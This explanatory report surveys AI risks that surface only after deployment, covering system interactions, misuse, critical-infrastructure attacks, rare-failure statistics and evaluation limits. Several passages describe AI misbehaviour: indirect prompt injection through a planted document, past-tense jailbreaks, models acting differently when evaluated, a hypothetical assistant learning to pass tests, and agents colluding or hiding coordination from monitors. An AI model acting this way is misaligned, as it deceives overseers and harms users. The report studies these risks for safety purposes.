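# AI risks that appear only in deployment: interactions between systems, unforeseen misuse, and attacks on AI in critical infrastructure

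## What a test before release holds fixed and deployment leaves open

Some failures of AI systems appear only after release, once a system works alongside other software, other organisations and people who may want to abuse it. A pre-deployment test (any evaluation before users receive the system) catches many problems but covers only what its designers include. Some failures depend on things outside the test, such as a database that another company maintains, a habit among a customer's staff, or an attacker who has not yet picked a target. These failures include harmful interactions between systems, misuse that the developer did not foresee, and attacks on AI systems inside critical infrastructure, meaning power, water, transport, health, communications, finance and other systems whose disruption would endanger the public or the economy.

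### An invented case

In an invented example, a water utility buys an assistant for its control room. The assistant is an AI agent, a language model that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with tools and observes the result. When an alarm comes in, it fetches the relevant maintenance documents, looks up sensor readings and attaches a short status label. The vendor tested it on several hundred past alarms before selling it, and it did well.

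In the first winter, a contractor files a document saying that a pressure sensor on one water main is faulty and that staff should disregard it. The contractor replaces the sensor nine days later, but nobody withdraws the document. When the main later bursts, the new sensor correctly registers the fall in pressure, but the assistant retrieves the old document and labels the alarm "known sensor fault". A second system, an alarm filter from a different supplier, moves every alarm with that label to the bottom of the screen. The operator has twenty minutes left on her shift and two other faults to hand over. She reads the top of the list, accepts the assistant's summary and goes home. By morning, part of the town has no water.

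Each component would pass its own test again the next day. The vendor's test scored the assistant on following the site's documents, and the filter's test scored the filter on shortening the list of alarms. This is an interaction failure, in which the harm comes from how components affect one another, though each behaves as it did in its own test.

The setting also matters because the assistant connects two kinds of computer system. Engineers call them information technology (IT), the office computers that handle email, documents and billing, and operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The stale document is on the IT side and the pump is on the OT side. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency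 (CISA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, specifically addresses such installations. The risks that CISA and its Australian co-author name include process models that drift over time and AI systems that lead to bypasses of safety procedures.

An invented case can only show how the pieces might fit together. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) likewise warns that its own hypothetical example cannot replace observation or capture the office politics and inherited habits that shape a real deployment.

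### The test as a set of fixed choices

Anyone who designs a test has to make decisions before running it, and each decision fixes a condition that will change in deployment. Six of these decisions matter most for what follows.

| Choice | In the test | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One version, with settings and safeguards on record | Updates, other hosting providers, customers' own adaptations |
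| Tools | The ones the evaluator connects, often without internet access | Whatever the customer connects, including other firms' software |
| Inputs | A finite set of items | Any document, reading or request, including stale and contradictory ones |
| Counterparties | None, or simulated ones | Staff, members of the public, other companies' systems and agents |
| Duration | One exchange, or a task with an end | Months or years of use |
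| Attacker | The threat model: a list of attackers, aims and routes | People who choose their aims after studying the product |

Evaluators fix test conditions on purpose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines an "evaluation protocol" as the full set of procedures in an evaluation: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. It says evaluators should record the model version, provider, prompt templates and scoring rules, and state whether the model's safeguards were on. Without that record, nobody could repeat the result or compare two models fairly. The guide also calls for external validity, meaning that results under test conditions should carry over to real ones,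 and says the protocol should approximate real use "as far as is practical".

The two aims conflict, because a tightly specified test gives a repeatable answer to a narrow question, and every step towards real use brings back some of the variation that the specification removed. The guide covers the most controlled kind of testing. It deals mainly with machine-graded tests of what a model can do and leaves tests of agents, adversarial probing and studies of human users to other documents. Methods that aim for realism still hold something fixed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), for instance, takes the openings of real past conversations and lets the new model write only the next reply.

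Even what the top row of the table lists can vary. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, two providers can host the same model with materially different capabilities, because they may allow different lengths of input or store the model's numbers at different precision. Output also varies when every setting is held constant. Even with a model's "temperature", the setting that governs randomness in its choice of words, at zero, some variation remains, for example from the way a provider groups requests for processing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this variation among the reasons for measuring systems after release as well as before. It also notes that most pre-deployment evaluations take place in controlled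 settings that "cannot account for real-world dynamics".

Duration is easy to overlook. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a fixed scoring rule) for generative AI consist of single, independent questions and answers. This format can show whether an answer is accurate, but not what people do with it or how their behaviour changes after a thousand good answers. The operator in the invented case trusts the label partly because it has been right all winter, and a test that lasts one exchange cannot capture how that trust builds.

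Open-ended deployment is use in which the developer fixes none of the inputs, tools, users, counterparties or duration. Most general-purpose AI products come close to this, though a developer that runs the model on its own computers keeps some control, such as over who may use it and how often.

### The 2023 statement

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams mostly discuss what a developer can do once a released model turns out to be dangerous, from restricting particular users to withdrawing the model. To show why developers need such measures, they first give four reasons to argue that testing before release is unlikely to identify every catastrophic risk.

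One reason tests before release leave questions open is that the tools are immature and the range of possible uses is very wide. The tools have improved since 2023, but less than one might hope. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a 2026 draft, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft that would help organisations build evaluations around their own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. Better tools and more money should continue to reduce this problem.

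Another is that a deceptive model might infer that it is being evaluated and behave well until the evaluation ends. A third is that some harms take years to develop. The authors' examples are new methods of misuse and the vulnerability that could follow from job losses in critical industries.

The remaining reason is that, as O'Brien and colleagues write, "certain risks may only exist in a less-bounded context than pre-deployment testing". They name three cases: adverse interactions with other systems, models or organisations; unexpected misuse by malicious actors; and adversarial attacks on systems integrated with critical infrastructure. The sentence gives no mechanism for any of the three, and the word "may" makes the claim tentative.

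The control room example gives a rough illustration of each risk. The burst main described above is an adverse interaction, in which nobody intends harm. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example if an employee with a valid login got the same assistant to help falsify maintenance records. An attack would occur if an outsider wrote the misleading document and slipped it into the utility's files. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads material that contains hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes such attacks as particularly difficult to defend against because they arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer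 controls. The innocent document and the planted one could be identical word for word, so only the writer's intention would separate an accident from an attack, and no test of the model can measure that.

O'Brien and colleagues also describe a separate source of risk, the improvement of a model after its release. Their fictional scenario shows how an ordinary setting can prevent harm. A company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour. Under the old limit, software that let the model act as an agent kept stalling a few minutes into each hour. Under the new one, the software becomes practical, businesses adopt it widely, and hostile groups use it in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The model has not changed, but even a careful evaluator working under the old limit could have learned little about what it would do under the new one.

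The paper covers only models that customers reach through an interface the developer controls. It leaves out models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot enforce restrictions on those.

### Three meanings of "untested"

Researchers now commonly say that testing cannot anticipate everything. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes the point about "complex social and technical environments", and Rao and colleagues make it about real-world dynamics. This agreement adds less evidence than it seems to, because the statement combines three claims that call for different responses.

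The weakest form of the claim that a failure appears only in deployment is that nobody tested for it. The vendor in the invented case could have included an out-of-date document in its tests but did not think of it. Such a test is easy to run once someone thinks of it, so testing before release could have caught the failure.

A stronger claim is that testing for it would be too expensive. If each of the six choices in the table had only ten possible values, there would be a million combinations. Running each combination ten times, to allow for variation in the output, would take about 19 years on a single machine at one minute per run. A thousand machines in parallel would finish in a week, so the limit is budget and time, and it eases as computing gets cheaper. Real inputs have vastly more than ten possible values, so evaluators test a sample, which may miss the combination that matters.

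The strongest claim is that the test cannot reproduce the failure because the cause of the failure lies outside the system being tested. The vendor does not own the alarm filter and may not know it exists. More test runs of the assistant alone will not produce the burst main, because the assistant never hides an alarm on its own.

This last claim depends on what counts as part of the system, though. If the utility lends the vendor its filter, or builds a replica of the control room with real operators in it, the test includes the cause, and the failure can be found with enough effort. Many failures thought to be irreproducible could probably be reproduced this way. A test would still leave out anything that does not yet exist: the update that the filter's supplier will write next year, the trust that operators build up over months of good labels, and the method that an attacker works out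 by studying the finished product. A tester can invent a stand-in for each of these, and it may reveal the right kind of weakness, but nobody will know how closely it resembles the real thing until after release.

A surprise after release is weak evidence for the strongest claim, because it fits all three claims. One has to ask each time whether a test could have included the cause.

### What the 2026 Report found

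Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Tests often overstate how useful a system will be because they leave out the complications of real tasks, and they can also miss dangers. The Report attributes the gap to three limitations of current methods.

Many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to measure. A model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. It may also have seen the questions during training, in which case a high score reflects memorization. Better tests can fix these faults.

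Good benchmark scores also fail to predict behaviour in use. In one study that the Report cites, models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms appear only during deployment, but the study seems to support a weaker claim. Since researchers could measure the errors, a developer could do so before release, so the example belongs with failures that nobody had tested for. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Testing at that volume would strain most budgets, but it could in principle find such failures before release.

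The third limitation is that testing before release cannot anticipate all future failures, because models are used in so many ways. The Report gives the example of people getting around a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Again, a tester could have tried this, and can try it now.

Other findings in the Report relate more closely to causes outside the model. One study found that a model's accuracy on its own does not reliably predict how well a person and the model perform together, as in the hurried operator's case. According to the Report, reliance on outdated information is among the problems that may appear only in real use. When several agents work together, errors can pass from one to the next, and agents that share an underlying model may fail in the same way at the same time. The claim of irreproducibility looks most plausible for failures between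 agents, but Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to the end of November 2025, found that empirical evidence on these failures from deployed systems was still limited.

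## Rare failures, large scale and changes after release

A short test can miss a rare failure even when it includes everything that causes it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed language models process billions every day. A model that does well in evaluation may therefore still fail after release.

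### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of its uses, and that a tester runs n independent tests and sees no failure. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make it very unlikely, so the tester can rule out any p for which the chance falls below 5%. The boundary lies where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the boundary is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three.

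If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that would be about 300 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but a model that fails 100 times a day would still pass all 10,000 tests more than a third of the time.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible at a million uses a day |
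|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3 a day |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 every 100 days |

Showing that a model fails less than once in 100 million uses takes about 300 million tests without a failure. At one minute per test, a thousand machines would need about seven months, and a single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate by more than half.

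These figures assume that the tester recognises every failure and that the tests contain the same mix of inputs as real use. If the grading software misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than showing that it is below a given limit. By the rule of three, 300,000 tests without a failure are enough to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of that size with a standard error of one-tenth of its value takes about ten million tests.

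Rare failures may not appear in the first days after release either. If a model fails once in a million uses and is used a million times a day, it will average one failure a day, but about 37% of days will have none.

### The older result for safety-critical software

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that their work on the problem began with requirements that some safety-critical systems fail with a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a low rate takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

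In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined whether statistical methods could avoid such numbers. One such method, the reliability growth model, extrapolates from the failures that engineers find and fix during development. Butler and Finelli concluded that these models could not remove the need for excessive testing.

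Another candidate was redundancy. Separate teams write their own versions of a program, and the system keeps working as long as enough versions agree. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But this gain depends on independence, and two teams may well make mistakes on the same difficult case. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to take the place of experimental evidence.

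Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered models of a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining several kinds of evidence would support a stronger claim than testing alone, but not one strong enough for the most demanding requirements. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding class of software, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

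The result limits what testers can prove and leaves open how reliable the software actually is. Its relevance to language models depends on the type of failure. A chatbot doesn't need to make fewer than one factual error in a billion hours, but where a single failure could be catastrophic, a developer needs a very low failure rate and has the same trouble demonstrating it. Adding a second model to check the first one's answers raises the question again of whether their failures are independent, since both may miss the same cases.

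### Forecasting from a small test

Evaluations usually run a request once and record whether the model behaved badly. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, try to get more information from each test by estimating the request's "elicitation probability", the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will probably look safe in a single run, but its elicitation probability is 0.001, which is useful evidence of a rare failure.

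The forecast uses only the riskiest requests. In a set of 1,000, the tenth riskiest shows roughly the risk level that 1 request in 100 reaches, and the riskiest shows the level that 1 in 1,000 reaches. If the level rises regularly as requests get rarer, a forecaster can extend the trend to 1 in 100,000, which is about the level to expect from the riskiest request in a deployment of 100,000.

To find that regularity, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest values from many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. The authors assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, in which the share of requests scoring above ψ falls exponentially at the top end:

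log(share above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then set the share to 1/n to estimate the score of the worst of n requests. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p for the worst request by the same factor.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds one time in a million and the worst of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If the same factor applies to each further tenfold increase in requests, −log₁₀ p falls to 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 requests, or about 1 success in 460 attempts, and to 1.78 for the worst of 100,000, or about 1 in 60. These projections would give a developer who had seen only the first 1,000 requests reason to worry.

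The argument for the Gumbel pattern relies partly on an analogy with the regular way language models improve during training, so the main evidence for it is the accuracy of the forecasts. In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers then used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000.

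The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so even a thousandfold error could be small in absolute terms. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

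As a shortcut, most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword instead of sampling full answers and judging them. In a smaller experiment with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was correct in 75% of cases when it forecast that at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test set, because checking a forecast for billions of requests would mean running billions of requests. They expect the fitted line to continue beyond that range, but nobody has checked it at that scale. The fit uses ten data points, so it is sensitive to chance, and a small test set may not reach the range where the Gumbel pattern applies. Unlike real attackers, their simulated attackers do not learn from failed attempts. The method also assumes that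 test and deployment requests come from the same distribution.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Estimating an elicitation probability takes many samples when the behaviour is rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

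To estimate such probabilities from fewer samples, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the altered one, so an answer that the altered model gives 100 times as often counts as one-hundredth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training), which outside evaluators often lack, and it uses another model to classify answers as harmful. The experiments covered only single requests to models that do not reason at length before answering.

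In their 2026 forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri report a larger saving on one small model, Qwen 3 4B. They blend the model with a less safe variant, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and use the trend to estimate how often the original model would comply. The saving applies to a narrower task than measuring a rate, which is identifying the requests that the model refused 100 times in a row but would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts.

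Kim and colleagues found another way to save samples, which relies on the fact that failures cluster. They varied the names and numbers in primary-school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. On one problem, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Once testers know where failures concentrate, they can sample there more heavily and correct the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. This cut the number of runs by a factor of 156 for one combination of model and problem, though the factor was below 20 for some others. Kim and colleagues left out combinations with too few failures to measure, and the error rates they report are mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The "five nines" in the paper's title refers to a success rate of 99.999%, which is still a goal.

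In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events without access to a model's weights, by breaking each event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces an unusually long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and the pattern continues for two more steps, the probability of the most extreme answers is 1 in 10,000. Each step needs only enough samples to measure a chance of one in ten. The team applied this method to runaway answer length in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution built on another model's vocabulary, and they warn that these probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

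These savings let a developer measure some failures that would otherwise appear only after release. Scale remains a problem, because even if a thirtyfold saving carried over to failure rates of 1 in 100 million, testing would still take ten million runs. A more serious difficulty is that every estimate holds only for a particular set of inputs.

### When the mix of inputs changes

A model's overall failure rate is an average weighted by how often each kind of input occurs, so it can change even if the model doesn't. For example, a model might fail on one in a million routine inputs and one in a hundred unusual ones. If unusual inputs make up 0.1% of the test, the overall rate is about 1 in 90,000. If they make up 10% of real use, the rate rises to about 1 in 1,000. Testing more inputs from the original mix would make the estimate of the first rate more precise but would not reveal the increase.

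Clustering makes such shifts more dangerous. A fraction that appears in a handful of test questions might appear in half of a particular business's calculations, giving that business a higher failure rate than the test average. Small changes in wording matter too. Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase harmful requests without trying to defeat safeguards, much as different users would word the same request differently. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to about one in five with the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

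Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the regular pattern in Jones and colleagues' forecasting data may reflect variety in the dataset's prompts more than variety in a model's answers in a given situation. If so, a new population of users could produce a different pattern, which a line fitted to the old one would not predict.

Developers can narrow the gap by building tests from past usage or from a small trial release. Jones and colleagues recommend both, but acknowledge that a trial release cannot account for changes over time and that people may use a more capable model in new ways. Replaying past conversations gives a realistic mix of requests, but Eshra and colleagues note that it is less precise for very rare behaviour. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst risks among unseen requests, but they drew both the unseen requests and those used to make the predictions at random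 from the same collection of rephrasings. They did not test the harder case, in which deployment brings requests of a different kind.

### New tools and untested updates

A model's abilities also depend on the software around it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but never upper bounds. A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better set-up.

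Their main example comes from the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of the flaws in one common class of software flaw. Researchers on the Naptime project then gave the same model better supporting software, and its success rate rose to 71% on a first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A developer who had approved the model because of the 5% result would have badly underestimated what it could do after one change to its supporting software.

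The rule of three no longer applies once a customer connects a new tool, because tests without failures limit the failure rate only for the model and software that the tester ran. O'Brien and colleagues expected improvements of this kind to arrive faster than new base models, which take developers months, and so to outpace assessments made before release.

Evaluators can reduce the surprise by working hard on their own supporting software. They may also have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could, in principle, assess the risk of misuse for an existing model, provided they are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. They think this condition is very hard to meet in practice. They also suggest, with much uncertainty, that future models may depend less on special software, so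 tests would reveal more of what they can do.

Developers also change the model itself after release. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a series of small updates may create risk if each one skips the assessment that a new model would receive. They present this as a possibility and describe no incident that such an update caused. Strictly speaking, each update resets the number of clean tests to zero. The old results are still some evidence if the new version behaves much like the old one, but showing that it does also requires testing. A developer who needs 300 million clean tests for one version can hardly repeat them every month.

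### Systems that learn or remember

Most deployed models don't learn from their users between updates, because developers freeze the weights before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explores what would happen if the weights kept changing with use. Researchers call this continual learning. The essay follows an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from programmers who accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

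In one scenario, CodeBot gradually learns how to exploit software flaws from conversations with legitimate security researchers. Nobody intends this, but after six months the results of the original test no longer match its abilities.

CodeBot could also come to refuse less and less over thousands of conversations, without any attack. Users sometimes object when it declines a request, and many of them have good reasons. If the system learns from what satisfies people, it will learn to give way after an objection, because that usually satisfies them. This depends on what the developer chooses to reward, and a developer could keep such conversations out of the learning process. But refusals rely on the same weights as other skills, so learning something unrelated might also weaken them.

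CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously during one. Further tests would then show how it behaves when tested, which may differ from how it behaves in use. The essay adds that continuous evaluation could teach such a system to pass evaluations. A developer could avoid this second problem by testing a copy that does not learn, but the result would start to go out of date as soon as the original resumed learning from its work.

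All three scenarios are hypothetical. In a January 2026 publication, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that the most advanced models did not yet have continual learning at scale. The author thought it was fairly distant by the standards of AI forecasts.

Some deployed assistants already have memory, which lets them recall earlier conversations or look up documents without changing their weights. An operator can delete a harmful entry from memory, but nobody yet knows how to remove a harmful pattern from weights as reliably. Memory is therefore much easier to repair, but changes to it can still make an earlier test invalid. The control-room assistant in the earlier example went wrong because of one stale document, although its weights had not changed. A test before release covers an assistant only with the memory the tester supplies, and after a year each customer's copy will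 hold different memory.

For systems whose weights do change, the essay proposes limiting how far a model may drift from the version evaluators tested, and re-evaluating it whenever it exceeds those limits. It also suggests logging what the model learns, keeping the parts that produce safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn, and checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are intact. Such checks might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes, but current methods for studying those mechanisms mostly assume that the model does not change.

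## Failures that arise when AI systems interact

Systems that never change can still fail when they react to one another. A 2011 case involving two pricing programs and no language model is simple enough to calculate.

### Two pricing programs and one book

In spring 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page and worked out how each seller set its price, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

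One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

a rise of about 27% a day. Early on, Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 for the dearer copy. Eight more rounds at this rate would bring it to about $23,698,700. The price actually peaked at $23,698,655.93, on 18 April, less than $50 away.

Each rule made some commercial sense. The first seller presumably had the book and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guesses that the second seller had no copy, hoped its many good reviews would attract a buyer anyway, and needed a price high enough to cover buying the book from someone else.

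Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, the first program would have settled at $99.83 and the second at $127.06. A seller who tested its program on the previous day's prices would have found nothing wrong, because those prices couldn't change in response. The prices rose because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, and each seller had chosen only one of them. If both had undercut by 0.17%, the price would have fallen instead, halving about every 200 rounds.

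On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Whoever corrected the price seems to have left the rules in place, since *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price was back up at $237.19 on 23 April. Either seller could have prevented the episode by capping its own price, without knowing anything about the other program.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

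*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies failures between agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different but overlapping goals reach one outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as between sellers in a market.

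The booksellers' loop fits this broad definition of conflict. The sellers were rivals, but neither was likely to sell a book for several million dollars, and both would have done better with realistic prices.

To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate model described each road scene in words, and the two copies then chose what to do. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while two copies without this training failed in only 2 of 40.

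The researchers chose conventions that clash, so the 31 failures don't indicate how often real vehicles would get in each other's way. But the training that made each model better suited to its own country's roads also made the two models work much worse together. Testing each model among others with the same training would have missed this.

Agents that share a goal can often avoid miscoordination by communicating. One announces what it will do and the others follow, since none has a reason to lie. They can still fail to coordinate when there is no time to communicate or when no agent detects the need to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models improve, but they don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may produce worse outcomes because they pursue their own goals more effectively.

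The report also lists seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of the three kinds of failure. Hammond and colleagues note that the list may be incomplete and that its entries overlap.

| Risk factor | How it can lead to failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another does not, so they misjudge each other, bargain badly or deceive |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent, or in which agents are connected, alters the behaviour of the whole group |
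| Selection pressures | Training, or customers' choices between products, favours agents that behave badly |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and create feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, so they miss agreements that would benefit everyone |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new weaknesses and new forms of attack |

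A developer can measure some causes of failures between AI systems, such as a tendency to deceive, in a single model. Others depend on decisions that customers make after release, including which agents they connect.

### When agents share a resource

Agents can also come into conflict without dealing with each other directly. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock left at the end of each month doubles, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes. A separate agent manages each fishing boat and takes 15 tonnes a month. Up to three boats can do this indefinitely, because three leave 55 tonnes, enough for the lake to recover fully. With a fourth boat, the stock falls to 40 tonnes and recovers only to 80. A month later it falls to 20 and recovers to 40, and in the third month the boats empty the lake.

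All four agents follow the rule that worked for three. The rule would have proved sustainable in a test with one, two or three boats, however long the test ran.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes experiments with GovSim, a benchmark that puts a group of language models in charge of a fishery, a pasture or a source of pollution. When given neutral instructions, the models used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although they could have chosen a sustainable strategy.

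Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of AI agents that share a daily allowance of requests to an online service. Each agent makes requests whenever they help with its task, so the team runs out well before the allowance renews. Work then stops even for agents that made few requests.

Explicitly instructing agents to conserve the resource may help, but they can still weigh short-term gains against conservation differently from how their owners would. Such an instruction also puts a careful organisation at a disadvantage, since competitors' agents can take whatever its own agents leave. Older research on human communities found that shared resources can survive with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated offences. These measures all need someone with authority over every user.

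### Collusion without communication

Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 500 litres a day at a profit of 10p a litre, earning £50 each. If one cuts its profit to 8p a litre and attracts every customer, it sells 1,000 litres and earns £80 a day until the other matches the cut. After that, each earns £40 a day.

If the rival takes a day to respond, the station that cut its price gains £30 once and then loses £10 a day, so by the fifth day it is worse off than if it had kept its old price. If the rival's program responds within an hour and both stations trade around the clock, the gain is only £1.25, and the station loses it within the next three hours. Fast price-matching therefore removes most of the reward for undercutting. A program that adjusts its prices according to past profits can end up charging high prices without exchanging any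 messages with its competitor.

According to Reid and colleagues, a study of German petrol stations found that profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing software. The programs were not language models and had no direct way to communicate. A study like this cannot control for everything else that changes in a market, so it is weaker evidence that the software caused the rise than an experiment would be.

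The evidence of collusion between language models comes from simulations. Reid and colleagues cite work in which language-model agents set prices above the competitive level in a simulated market. In another experiment, GPT-4o agents playing repeated two-player games developed simple signals of the kind hidden collusion would need. These results don't show how common such behaviour is among deployed agents, but they suggest that agents could collude even if their owner asked only for higher profits.

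A seller has little reason to look for this failure, because the seller profits from it and customers pay. It could inspect the agent's written reasoning for signs of coordination, but training the agent to avoid those signs might teach it to coordinate less visibly. A marketplace operator can look for prices that move together, but that evidence is ambiguous because a shared cost can have the same effect. When crude oil becomes more expensive, for example, every petrol station charges more.

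### When many systems react to the same signal

In the 2010 flash crash, US share prices collapsed suddenly, erasing roughly $1 trillion in market value before they recovered. Reid and colleagues count algorithmic trading among the causes. Hammond and colleagues use the crash as a case study of network effects and destabilising dynamics.

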